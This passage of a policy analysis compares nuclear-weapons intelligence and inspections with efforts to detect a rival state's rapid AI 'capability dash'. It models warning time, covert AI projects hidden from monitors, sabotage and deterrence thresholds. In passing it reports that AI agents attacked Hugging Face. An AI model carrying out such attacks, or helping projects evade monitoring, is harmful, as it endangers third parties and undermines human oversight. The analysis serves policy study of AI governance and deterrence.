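Intelligence estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. Inspectors check only declared plants, but their presence makes secret work harder to hide. Agencies also learned from the commitments a state refused to make. When India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they correctly inferred that it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so agencies lack this kind of evidence about a rival's AI plans.

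The organisation of intelligence work also affected what it detected. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence succeeded against Hitler's nuclear programme and failed against Stalin's because Groves ran the first effort centrally and nobody did the same for the second. The official American inquiry into the failure to foresee India's 1974 nuclear test similarly found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports pointing to a test, and that each part of the system had assumed "the other guy" was responsible for getting hard evidence. Even the best agency had large gaps. Bollfrass writes in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* that the CIA missed Israel's reactor at Dimona and that other countries' services did worse.

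### Breakout time

Once inspectors know how much uranium and how many centrifuges a state has, they can estimate its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. This doesn't include making the bomb itself, which could take months more.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment is about 28 kilograms of uranium. Making it from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units, but making it from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent takes only about 60, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Breakout time is then

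separative work needed ÷ work the centrifuges do in a year.

Iran's oldest centrifuges each do about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, so 5,000 of them do about 4,500. They would need about 14 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium, but about five days from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, not counting the time it takes to rearrange the machines.

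The nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran to about that many centrifuges and a small stock of low-enriched uranium, to keep its breakout time at a year or more. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran installed better centrifuges and in 2021 began enriching to 60 per cent. By May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the breakout time was probably less than one week. The IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion within a month was by then too slow, although inspectors were visiting Iran's main plants far more often than once a month.

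The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan nine days later, and Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had not been able to verify the stock for five months and that a check was long overdue. The bombing had damaged the enrichment plants, but it also left the attackers knowing much less about the material. Outsiders had known the amount almost to the kilogram before the attacks, but afterwards could only guess how much had survived and where it was. Iran could have moved all of it in a few lorries.

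Nobody can calculate a breakout time for an AI project in this way. An analyst might know how many chips Meridia has, which would correspond to Iran's centrifuges. To know how much work remained, he would also need to know how far Meridia's best model and methods had advanced. That progress corresponds to Iran's stock of enriched uranium, but inspectors cannot weigh it as they can uranium. There is also no agreed amount of capability, equivalent to the 25 kilograms, beyond which a project becomes a weapon.

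### Nuclear plants and data centres compared

| | Nuclear programme | AI project | Easier to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium ore is common, and a state can build its own enrichment plant | A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips | AI, for now |
| Plant size | A centrifuge plant fits inside a mountain and uses little power | A large training site uses 100 megawatts or more | AI |
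| Emissions | Particles and gases that identify the process | Heat that looks much the same whatever the chips are doing | Nuclear |
| Test event | An explosion that shakes the ground | Tests that run on a computer indoors | Nuclear |
| Dual use | Few civil plants, most of them under inspection | Millions of chips serving ordinary customers | Nuclear |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | The weights copy in minutes or hours | Nuclear |

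Enriching uranium for a bomb takes far less power than running a large AI data centre. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit of separative work. At that rate, a plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year from natural uranium needs about 30 kilowatts on average for its centrifuges, less than a single rack of modern AI chips. Iran's older machines need several times more, which is still a tiny fraction of Meridia's 100 megawatts. Fordow was hard to find because it was small and cool enough to put under a mountain, whereas a large data centre is too big and gives off too much heat.

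Older enrichment plants used far more electricity. Gaseous diffusion, the method Argentina used at Pilcaniyeu, needs about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, some 48 times as much as a modern centrifuge. States took decades to switch from diffusion to centrifuges, and each switch made hidden plants more practical. If AI training becomes three times as efficient every year, a 48-fold gain will take about three and a half years. Large facilities are easier to detect, and observers could lose that advantage much faster than they did with uranium, at least for projects that aim only for today's level of capability.

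Uranium particles also let inspectors detect past activity. Syria demolished what was left of the building at al-Kibar and buried the site, but IAEA inspectors who took samples there in 2008 found particles of processed uranium. Training a model leaves no comparable physical trace in a data centre. If Meridia trains a forbidden model, deletes the logs and goes back to serving customers, an inspector who arrives a year later will find the same chips in the same racks. Purchase records would still show how many chips there were, but evidence of how they were used would survive only in people's memories and in any files Meridia had overlooked.

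A nuclear test is of limited use as a warning because it normally comes after the state has a working device. A state can also build a bomb without testing it. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never had a full test, and South Africa built six bombs without testing one. India said it set off two very small devices on 13 May 1998, two days after its larger tests, and the world's seismic stations did not detect them. But evidence of a test does settle arguments about whether a state has the bomb, as radioactive dust from the 1949 Soviet test eventually did in Washington. The closest AI equivalent may be the Hugging Face break-in, but it settled very little at first.

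AI and nuclear technology both have peaceful uses, and in the nuclear case these can both help and hinder intelligence agencies. In separate work, Miller found that a civil energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, because it brings in foreign suppliers and inspectors. But Bollfrass found that agencies were also more likely to misjudge programmes that produced nuclear energy. A large civil industry seems to make nuclear activity easier to notice but its purpose harder to determine.

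The definition of a weapons programme can also cause confusion. In 2007 American agencies announced that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment, the part that worried the White House most. According to a CIA account, the footnote was overlooked in the uproar that followed. An agency reporting that China had "no superintelligence programme" would face the same problem if a Chinese company was automating its research for commercial reasons.

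In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays where it is and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. A big cluster of chips is as easy to find as a silo, but its purpose is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. Daley adds that inspecting a cluster reveals more than inspectors are looking for. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A state worried about this would share less, leaving its rival more doubtful and likely to demand more. Test-ban negotiators, by contrast, could narrow their dispute to the number of inspection visits a year.

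The most important difference may be that AI models can be copied, which affects how long a discovery remains useful. Israel found Syria's al-Kibar reactor after six years and still acted in time, because Syria had only one such reactor and could not copy it elsewhere. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology based on stolen designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but each buyer then had to build plants and enrich uranium for years. A state that copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, and it may already have those. Daley points out that an inspection system supplies "information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden run after the owner has trained and copied the model.

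## Warning time against the speed of a capability dash

Daley's inspectors arrive too late to stop a capability dash, which is a rival's rapid push from its current AI systems to a decisive capability. To stop one, a state must learn of it, believe the evidence and act before it ends.

### What has to fit inside the dash

The detection lag is the time from the start of the dash to the first report of it. The assessment lag runs from that report until the state's leaders accept that it is true. The response lag covers deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for it to take effect. Detection is timely only if

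detection lag + assessment lag + response lag < length of the dash.

Warning time runs from the first report to the end of the dash, when action would come too late. It has to be longer than the assessment and response lags combined. The dash may end before superintelligence, for instance when the owner of a strong enough model copies it to places a rival cannot reach.

Detection takes longer when a laboratory starts the dash on chips it already owns and tells few people. If spies steal the research plan and learn of the dash before it begins, the detection lag is negative. Assessment takes longer if there is only one source, if the rival may be planting false reports, or if ministers doubt that AI could be decisive. A second check made the Norvian alarms much more reliable, but Norvia would have to wait for the result.

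The response lag depends mostly on preparation. A government that has already broken into the laboratory's network and agreed on its response might act within days, while one that still has to write the malware and consult its allies might need months. An escalation ladder adds time because its early steps are meant to give the rival a chance to back down.

Sabotage may also only slow the dash. In its analysis of MAIM, MIRI points out that developers can restore the last version they saved before an attack. It adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about an AI race between the United States and China, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but, in Abecassis's limited experience, never stopped them.

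Suppose Meridia is eight weeks from finishing, each attack sets it back six weeks, and Norvia can mount one every eight weeks. Four attacks would stretch the last eight weeks to 32. Norvia would gain 24 weeks, but it would need some other way to end the danger before Meridia finished.

### A start that outsiders can date

Norvia cannot use the inequality unless it knows roughly when the dash began. If it hears in May that AI does most of Meridia's research, the dash may have begun in February or may not have begun at all. Norvia then cannot tell whether it has weeks left or a year.

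The usual starting points for a capability dash are hard to date even from inside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, measures time from the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. A laboratory would have to try working without human coders to be sure it had one. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer full automation of research as the red line, but that is no easier to date if managers hand over tasks one at a time.

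A more useful marker for the start of a dash is an event with a date, such as a laboratory moving half of the chips that serve its customers to research, or no longer requiring human approval for experiments. Neither event would match the real start exactly, but a spy could report either, and customers might notice the first.

### What the forecasts measure

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the view that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days to weeks, but his essay gives no such figure. He writes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss any of the projections behind their own figure of months to years. They also write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it begins research at machine speed, which fits poorly with their claim that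 rivals would have plenty of time.

The AI Futures Project has published some of the most detailed forecasts, most of them by Eli Lifland. He discussed the subject in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the group released Plan A in July 2026 but published that August. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports newer estimates from Lifland's comparison of possible American plans.

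| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of April 2025 | Automated coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26 per cent chance of under one year, 43 per cent of under three |
| Lifland's own judgement, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30 per cent chance of under one year, 60 per cent of under three |
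| Lifland's interview with AXRP | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten |
| Lifland's comparison of plans, 2026, for a race at nearly full speed | Automated coder | AI capable of taking over | Median about one year |

These forecasts support "months to years" much better than "days to weeks". The model's fastest runs still take months to go from fully automated research to superintelligence, and in its slowest runs the acceleration fades until the project gets more chips. But none of the forecasts gives a separate probability for a dash of under a month. Lifland's 30 per cent covers any duration from a few days to almost a year.

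The forecasts also probably overstate how much time the recursion red line would allow, because they start too early. Lifland's two years start when an automated coder can write all the code, but Hendrycks and Khoja's recursion begins only when AI does the rest of the research too, so part of the two years would be over before anyone crossed the red line. The forecasts that run until superintelligence may also end too late. They require an AI to beat the best human at nearly every mental task, by twice as much as the best human beats a median professional. An AI well short of that might be able to disable Norvia's defences.

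The five rows are also not independent, because Lifland worked on all of them. His colleague Kokotajlo trusts the group's model less for how long the dash will last than for when it will begin. At the end of 2025, he expected little evidence about the dash's length to appear in 2026.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI research will be automated, not how long a dash would take. It also finds that changing a single assumption in the AI Futures Model, about how the growth of AI's ability to do long tasks changes over time, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The start of a dash is therefore very hard to predict.

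Subtracting one forecast date from another can also mislead. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top human experts were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because both distributions have long tails. A planner who subtracted the dates would think he had more than twice as long as Lifland expects.

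A dash that comes sooner may also be faster. In 17 per cent of the model's simulations, AI's growing skill at choosing experiments sped up research at least as sharply as *AI 2027* had assumed. This happened in 35 per cent of the simulations in which superhuman coding arrived in 2027. If so, observers would get the least warning when they had also had the least time to prepare. Kokotajlo is not sure that an earlier dash would be faster, because a later one could use many more chips.

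The owner can also decide how fast to go. According to Hamamoto, Lifland's median estimate rises from one year in an open race to two or three if the United States sabotages China and uses its bigger lead to work on safety, and to about six under a verified slowdown. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures. But an owner who expects sabotage may be unwilling to go slower, so rivals should not plan on the longer times without an agreement.

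### Three weeks, six months and two years

Suppose Norvia needs four weeks to detect a dash, six to assess the report, and eight to decide, act and see results. These illustrative lags add up to 18 weeks.

| Length of Meridia's dash | Result with lags of 18 weeks | Lag that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 15 weeks too late | Detection |
| 26 weeks | 8 weeks to spare | Assessment |
| 104 weeks | 86 weeks to spare | Response |

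In the three-week dash, the first report arrives a week after Meridia has finished, so better assessment cannot help. Norvia could prepare by placing malicious software in Meridia's network, giving its own officers standing orders and recruiting a source whom Norvia's leaders trust. If these preparations cut assessment to five days and the response to two, Norvia would still have to detect the dash within two weeks. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign service would have to be almost as quick as the owner was. The standing orders would also leave Norvia hardly any time to discover if the source was wrong.

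Norvia has some slack in the six-month dash, but its leaders could easily use it up by asking for more evidence. If waiting for a second source extended assessment from six weeks to 15, the total would be 27 weeks, one week longer than the dash. Israel bombed al-Kibar about six months after obtaining photographs of the inside. At that pace, Norvia would have to know about Meridia's dash on the day it began.

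The two-year dash leaves Norvia so much time that the danger is delay. Its leaders might watch for a year, because each month's report would show only a small change and an attack would always seem easier to justify after one more report. Meanwhile, Meridia could strengthen its defences or spread its work over more sites, which would lengthen the response lag. Norvia could also discover the dash too late. Assessment and response take 14 weeks, so it must detect the dash within 90 weeks, or about 21 months. Outsiders took between one and two years to learn of Iran's plant at Natanz, so even a two-year dash could take Norvia by surprise.

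These cases weaken the claim that a dash lasting months to years would give rivals plenty of time. Two years would probably be enough if they detected the dash within the first year. Six months would be enough only for a government that had prepared and was willing to act on imperfect evidence.

### Moving the starting line back

A red line that Meridia must cross before the dash begins adds time to Norvia's side of the inequality. The lags then have to be shorter than

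length of the dash + time between crossing the earlier line and starting the dash.

Suppose the dash itself takes three weeks and that Norvia can see exactly which projects have crossed each line. Two of Meridia's projects will eventually attempt a dash.

| Red line | Weeks from crossing it to the end of the dash | Projects that cross it | Share that attempt a dash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research | 3 | 2 | 100 per cent |
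| AI does all the coding | 29 | 10 | 20 per cent |
| One site has 100,000 H100-equivalents | 107 | 40 | 5 per cent |

With lags of 18 weeks, Norvia would act too late if it waited for a project to cross the research line, but would have 11 weeks to spare if it acted at the coding line. If it attacks every project that crosses the coding line, however, eight of its ten targets will be harmless. At the chip line, it would have 89 weeks to spare but would attack 38 harmless sites to stop two dangerous ones. Better spying would not remove these false positives, because they all come from where Norvia drew the line.

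Another advantage of the chip line is that Norvia can count cooling units from space instead of waiting for an agent to describe how a laboratory divides its work, which would probably shorten both its detection and assessment lags. If both sides had agreed to the chip limit, every crossing would be a violation, so the 38 harmless sites would no longer count as false positives.

Norvia need not attack when Meridia crosses the first line. It could use the chip line to decide which laboratories to watch. At the coding line, it could demand an inspection and prepare sabotage in case Meridia refused. A mistaken inspection would do far less harm than a mistaken attack. By the time AI did all the research, Norvia would have finished much of the work that normally takes it 18 weeks. This is probably the best use of an early line, although Meridia might see the preparations as the start of an attack.

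### An open dash and a covert one

An open dash takes place in data centres that rivals already know about. It is likely to be fast because a leading laboratory can reassign many of its existing chips to AI research. Rivals may not notice the change.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could keep such a change secret for a few months. It lists several common objections: the company might need customers to train powerful models, foreign spies would probably find out, employees could leak, and the project's computing and energy use would be hard to hide. The last objection is weak if the data centre was already running at full power. Leaks are more likely, but at the rate assumed for Meridia's covert project, 200 insiders would have only about a 40 per cent chance of exposing it within three months. If the company did need customers, it would have to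 give them a recent model, which rivals could test.

A covert dash would use a small share of the chips, kept at hidden sites. It could take years to detect, but also years to complete. Summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would notice. The group's best guess is a 10 per cent chance that the project matches top human experts before 2040 undetected. In the same reply, the member put the chance that the deal collapses or becomes much weaker by then at about 50 per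 cent. If those figures are roughly right, an open dash after the deal fails is a greater danger than the covert project.

How slow the covert dash would be depends on how much research slows down when chips are scarce. Suppose the leading laboratory would need a year. If the speed of research is proportional to computing power, a project with a thirtieth of it needs 30 years. If speed rises only with the square root, because clever researchers can partly make up for missing chips, the project needs

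√30 ≈ 5.5 years.

Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data which of the two is closer to the truth. The difference matters for detection. Syria hid what it was building at al-Kibar for about six years, and that much secrecy would be too short to cover the 30-year project but just long enough to cover the shorter one.

The amount of hidden computing power is uncertain too. Epoch AI's upper estimate for chips smuggled into China is about three times what the covert project has in one branch of the group's scenario. If a project had that many chips and the leading laboratories' total stayed the same, the square-root dash would take about three years. But those chips would be old by 2029, when the scenario's deal begins.

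### What a better algorithm would change

Most objections to the group's argument are about algorithms. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such a method, each could run many superintelligences without the other knowing. Counting chips would then give hardly any protection.

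Others doubt that this will happen. One participant estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small project would get little benefit from it. The AI Futures Project replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading projects use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs, for example, without making them work. This is reasonable evidence about research by humans, but weaker evidence about a project in which thousands of AI systems search for such a design.

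Even a moderate improvement would change the timing. If an algorithm made the covert project's chips ten times as productive, the project would have the equivalent of a third of the leading laboratory's computing power instead of a thirtieth.

| How research speed depends on computing power | Covert dash with ordinary algorithms | Covert dash with the better algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 30 years | 3 years |
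| Square root | 5.5 years | 1.7 years |

In the second row, the dash now ends before outsiders might have discovered a site as well hidden as Natanz. Without an agreement, however, the open laboratories would also use a published algorithm and stay far ahead. The covert project could still become dangerous, but it would be unlikely to dominate them. It gains a decisive advantage more easily if the others have agreed to stop or to avoid the algorithm, so an agreement that slows the open laboratories also makes it more important to find the covert project.

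Plan A's publication rule would give a covert project the open companies' ideas. To limit the damage, Plan A has the open projects advance mainly through more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. Publication would also help observers, who would know that a covert project had access to at least the published ideas. If a laboratory kept its method secret and a spy stole it, observers might not know that the covert dash had become faster.

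Stolen weights would save still more time. If the model already did most of the laboratory's research, a thief could start partway through the dash. His chips would still limit how many copies he could run and how many experiments they could do, but estimates based on his starting from public models would overstate the time he needed.

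## What uncertain observation means for deterrence

A threat of sabotage is meant to persuade a rival's leaders not to start a dash. It can work only if they expect somebody to notice. If Meridia's leaders were sure that Norvia could not see their project, Norvia's threat would not deter them, however severe it was.

### The chance of being caught

Meridia's leaders do not have to be certain of discovery, though. Suppose the project is worth *G* to them if nobody stops it, and they lose *L* if Norvia does. If *q* is the chance that Norvia stops it, they should hold back whenever *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, or

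*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the penalty is as large as the prize, they should hold back at any chance above 50 per cent. If it is four times as large, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative, like all those about Norvia and Meridia.

A state whose AI project is stopped may lose much less than it would have gained by succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman and his RAND colleagues that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Meridia would then risk little more than the money it had spent. If that was a ninth of what it hoped to gain, it would go ahead unless the chance of being stopped was above 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even an undeterred rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. That spending might slow the project, but it would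 not deter the rival from pursuing it.

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Threatening only the project is denial, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than cause delay. To make *L* large, Norvia would have to threaten other things that Meridia values, which is much more dangerous. MIRI adds that leaders are often averse to risk, so a good chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the odds favour the gamble. Fear that a rival will succeed first could instead make them more willing to gamble.

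The chance *q* is also lower than the detection rate. Suppose Norvia detects the project 90 per cent of the time, its leaders act before the dash ends in half of those cases, and the sabotage then works 70 per cent of the time. Norvia would then stop the project just under a third of the time.

Mistaken attacks also weaken deterrence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a state that receives unreliable signals of cyberattacks and must decide whether to retaliate. A potential attacker may face retaliation even if he does nothing, so only the added risk from attacking deters him. Similarly, if Norvia sabotages 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones, Meridia lowers its risk of sabotage by 85 percentage points by keeping its project harmless. If Norvia becomes more suspicious and sabotages 95 per cent of dangerous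 projects and 40 per cent of harmless ones, keeping the project harmless lowers the risk by only 55 points.

Having several rivals strengthens deterrence, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect any one of them to disable a project it considers an unacceptable risk. If three rivals each independently stop 20 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones, together they stop about 49 per cent of the dangerous projects and 14 per cent of the harmless ones. Keeping a project harmless then lowers its chance of being stopped by 35 percentage points, compared with 15 when there is one rival, but a harmless project is almost three times as likely to be attacked.

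### How far to trust an alarm

Suppose Norvia has drawn a red line and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Meridia is crossing it. Norvia's analysts raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if Meridia is crossing the line and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. The chance that an alarm is right is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 27 per cent.

Out of 1,000 such situations, Meridia would be crossing the line in 20, and the analysts would notice 18 of those. They would also raise 49 false alarms. When they raise no alarm, the chance that Meridia is crossing the line falls to about 0.2 per cent.

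Successful deterrence makes alarms less believable. If Norvia's threats lowered the initial chance of a crossing from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, only about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct. Norvia might then start to ignore them, which would give Meridia more reason to cheat.

### When acting looks worthwhile

Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, *M* the cost of failing to act on a true one, and *p* the chance that the alarm is right. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and waiting costs *pM*, so acting looks better whenever

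*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

This agrees with the rule that an attack looks better when *p* > *C*/*D*. If a conflict causes a loss of *C* whether or not the alarm was right, and an attack prevents a loss of *D*, then *F* is *C* and *M* is *D* − *C*.

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Act above | Before anyone looks (2 per cent) | After an alarm (27 per cent) | After no alarm (0.2 per cent) |
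|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50 per cent | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 3 times as bad | 25 per cent | Wait | Act | Wait |
| 99 times as bad | 1 per cent | Act | Act | Wait |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1 per cent | Act | Act | Act |

Leaders who think a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm would act on every alarm, even though 73 per cent of the alarms would be false. If they thought a miss was 99 times as bad, they would attack even without an alarm, unless their analysts had looked and found nothing, so good intelligence would be useful mainly for preventing a war. If they thought it was 999 times as bad, they would attack whatever their analysts reported.

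Believing that their state's survival is at stake pushes leaders towards the bottom of the table. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage this belief by arguing that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way, and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no decisive moment approaching. If so, the two governments were then nearer the top of the table. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider a preventive war over advanced AI unlikely in absolute terms. But Mazarr wrote seven months before China's minister of state security called AI a new arena for great-power rivalry, and leaders' fears could grow much faster than their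 intelligence services could improve.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reached a similar conclusion about military build-ups in general. If everyone can see a state's decision to arm, the threat of a preventive war deters it from arming and peace prevails. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish before its rivals can respond. Because the rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

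However, Baliga and colleagues show that a state can weaken deterrence by pursuing too much certainty, so better intelligence does not always help. Suppose Norvia acts when the chance of a crossing is above 25 per cent, and every alarm meets that threshold. A new sensor then lets its analysts separate strong alarms from weak ones. Strong alarms occur in 30 per cent of crossings and are never wrong. Weak alarms occur in another 60 per cent of crossings but also in 5 per cent of harmless cases, so only about 20 per cent of them are right. Norvia now ignores the weak alarms. It no longer attacks harmless projects, but it responds to only 30 per cent of crossings instead of 90, which gives Meridia more reason to risk crossing.

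Norvia could promise to act on weak alarms too. Such a commitment can improve deterrence in the model, though Baliga and colleagues find that a state should sometimes commit to retaliating less after an ambiguous signal. Norvia would have to attack on evidence that was wrong four times out of five, and its leaders would be tempted to break the promise.

### Lines that outsiders can see

A project can cross a red line and still be harmless, although the analysis so far has treated every crossing as dangerous. Norvia therefore needs to know both whether Meridia crossed the line and how often projects that cross it are dangerous. The table gives invented values for four possible lines, on the assumption that mistaken reports always concern harmless projects.

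| Red line | Main evidence | Report is right | Project over the line is dangerous | Chance of danger after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large new cluster of chips | Satellite images | 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| A training run above a compute threshold | Chip counts, plus an insider or a network tap | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| An intelligence recursion | Insiders and stolen messages | 27 per cent | 80 per cent | 22 per cent |
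| A named capability, such as disabling a power grid | Tests of released models, or stolen test results | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 18 per cent |

The exact values matter less than the pattern that the lines easiest to see are the least closely tied to danger. Most large clusters serve ordinary customers. A recursion is much more alarming, but it may begin on chips that everyone already knows about.

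Estimates of a site's computing capacity are also too rough to show whether it is just over a cluster limit, and Meridia could build two sites just below the limit. Delaney suggests that without a numerical limit, the United States could enlarge its clusters and training runs in small steps, a tactic called salami slicing.

A compute threshold comes closer to what worries a government, because it concerns how a rival uses its chips. But that use is hard to see from outside, and the government would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, perhaps without knowing how good its rival's algorithms were.

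Naming a capability is the most direct way to tell a rival what to avoid. According to MIRI, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Outsiders can test only released models for these capabilities, and the results may be misleading. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour and often off target.

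On these figures, a government that acted only above 25 per cent would not attack over any of the four lines. One that acted above 15 per cent would attack over a recursion or a named capability. A government frightened enough to act at 4 per cent would also attack very large clusters, and about 95 per cent of those targets would be harmless.

### The case for vague threats and mild responses

One response to poor visibility is to keep the threat vague. If Norvia announced the exact level of AI progress at which it would attack, Meridia could work right up to that level, and Norvia would have to attack on weak evidence or lose credibility. A vague threat may persuade Meridia to leave a safety margin, and it leaves Norvia free to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues would still have states make clear how they might respond, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

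Weak evidence can also justify a mild response more easily than a severe one. Suppose demanding an explanation brings a net loss of 1 if the project is harmless and a net benefit of 20 if it is dangerous. For covert sabotage, the figures are 10 and 60, and for a missile strike, 100 and 90. The demand is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 5 per cent, sabotage if it is above about 14 per cent, and the strike if it is above about 53 per cent. An alarm that is right 27 per cent of the time would therefore justify a demand or sabotage, but not a missile strike. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time for negotiations.

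But covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival can learn from early attacks that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend cyberattacks that look like ordinary faults, because training runs are unpredictable anyway. A rival that mistakes such an attack for a software bug receives no warning. Baliga and colleagues recall that Iran blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. An open cyberattack would send a much clearer warning, but at greater risk of retaliation.

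A mild option can also weaken a severe threat. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, gaining a less destructive weapon sometimes makes a state worse at deterrence, although gaining a more destructive one always helps. If Meridia expected sabotage instead of missiles, it might decide the risk was worth taking.

The mild options may also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Norvia would then need much stronger evidence before acting, but the laboratory would be harder to observe. This is one reason Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM.

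### The case against relying on threats

Mazarr would respond to poor visibility in the opposite way, by relying on mutual promises and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive attack. Resilience lowers *M*. If better defences made a miss only nine times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 99 times, Norvia's threshold for acting would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. It would no longer attack on suspicion alone, even if its intelligence had not improved. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience and would not try to restrict the pace of AI progress, so their strategy does not depend on noticing when a rival crosses a line.

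Mazarr would keep the threat to retaliate after an actual attack, which is usually easier to notice than a dangerous project. It can still be hard to tell who was responsible for the attack. Baliga and colleagues describe how in 1998 the Pentagon traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team, when the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

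A leading state could also try to make its success less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it would not use that advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty. The state sends a signal, which the rival observes before deciding whether to start a preventive conflict. The signal can disadvantage the state that sends it in several ways, for instance by restricting its later choices or by requiring a sacrifice in advance. A rival that believes the signal has less to fear from waiting.

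Delaney doubts that such promises could bind a state once it had a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He mentions that the United States could write into its AI models' specifications that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, but China lacks the kind of access it would need to check that the models followed this rule. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

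A promise not to attack would also leave both sides able to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly argue that frightened leaders might break such a promise, and that it would be better to have agreed in advance on limited responses.

Mazarr's plan could also make observation harder, because he suggests hiding and dispersing parts of America's AI infrastructure to protect it from attack. This might make the United States feel safer, but China would have less evidence that the Americans were not preparing a sudden push ahead in AI.
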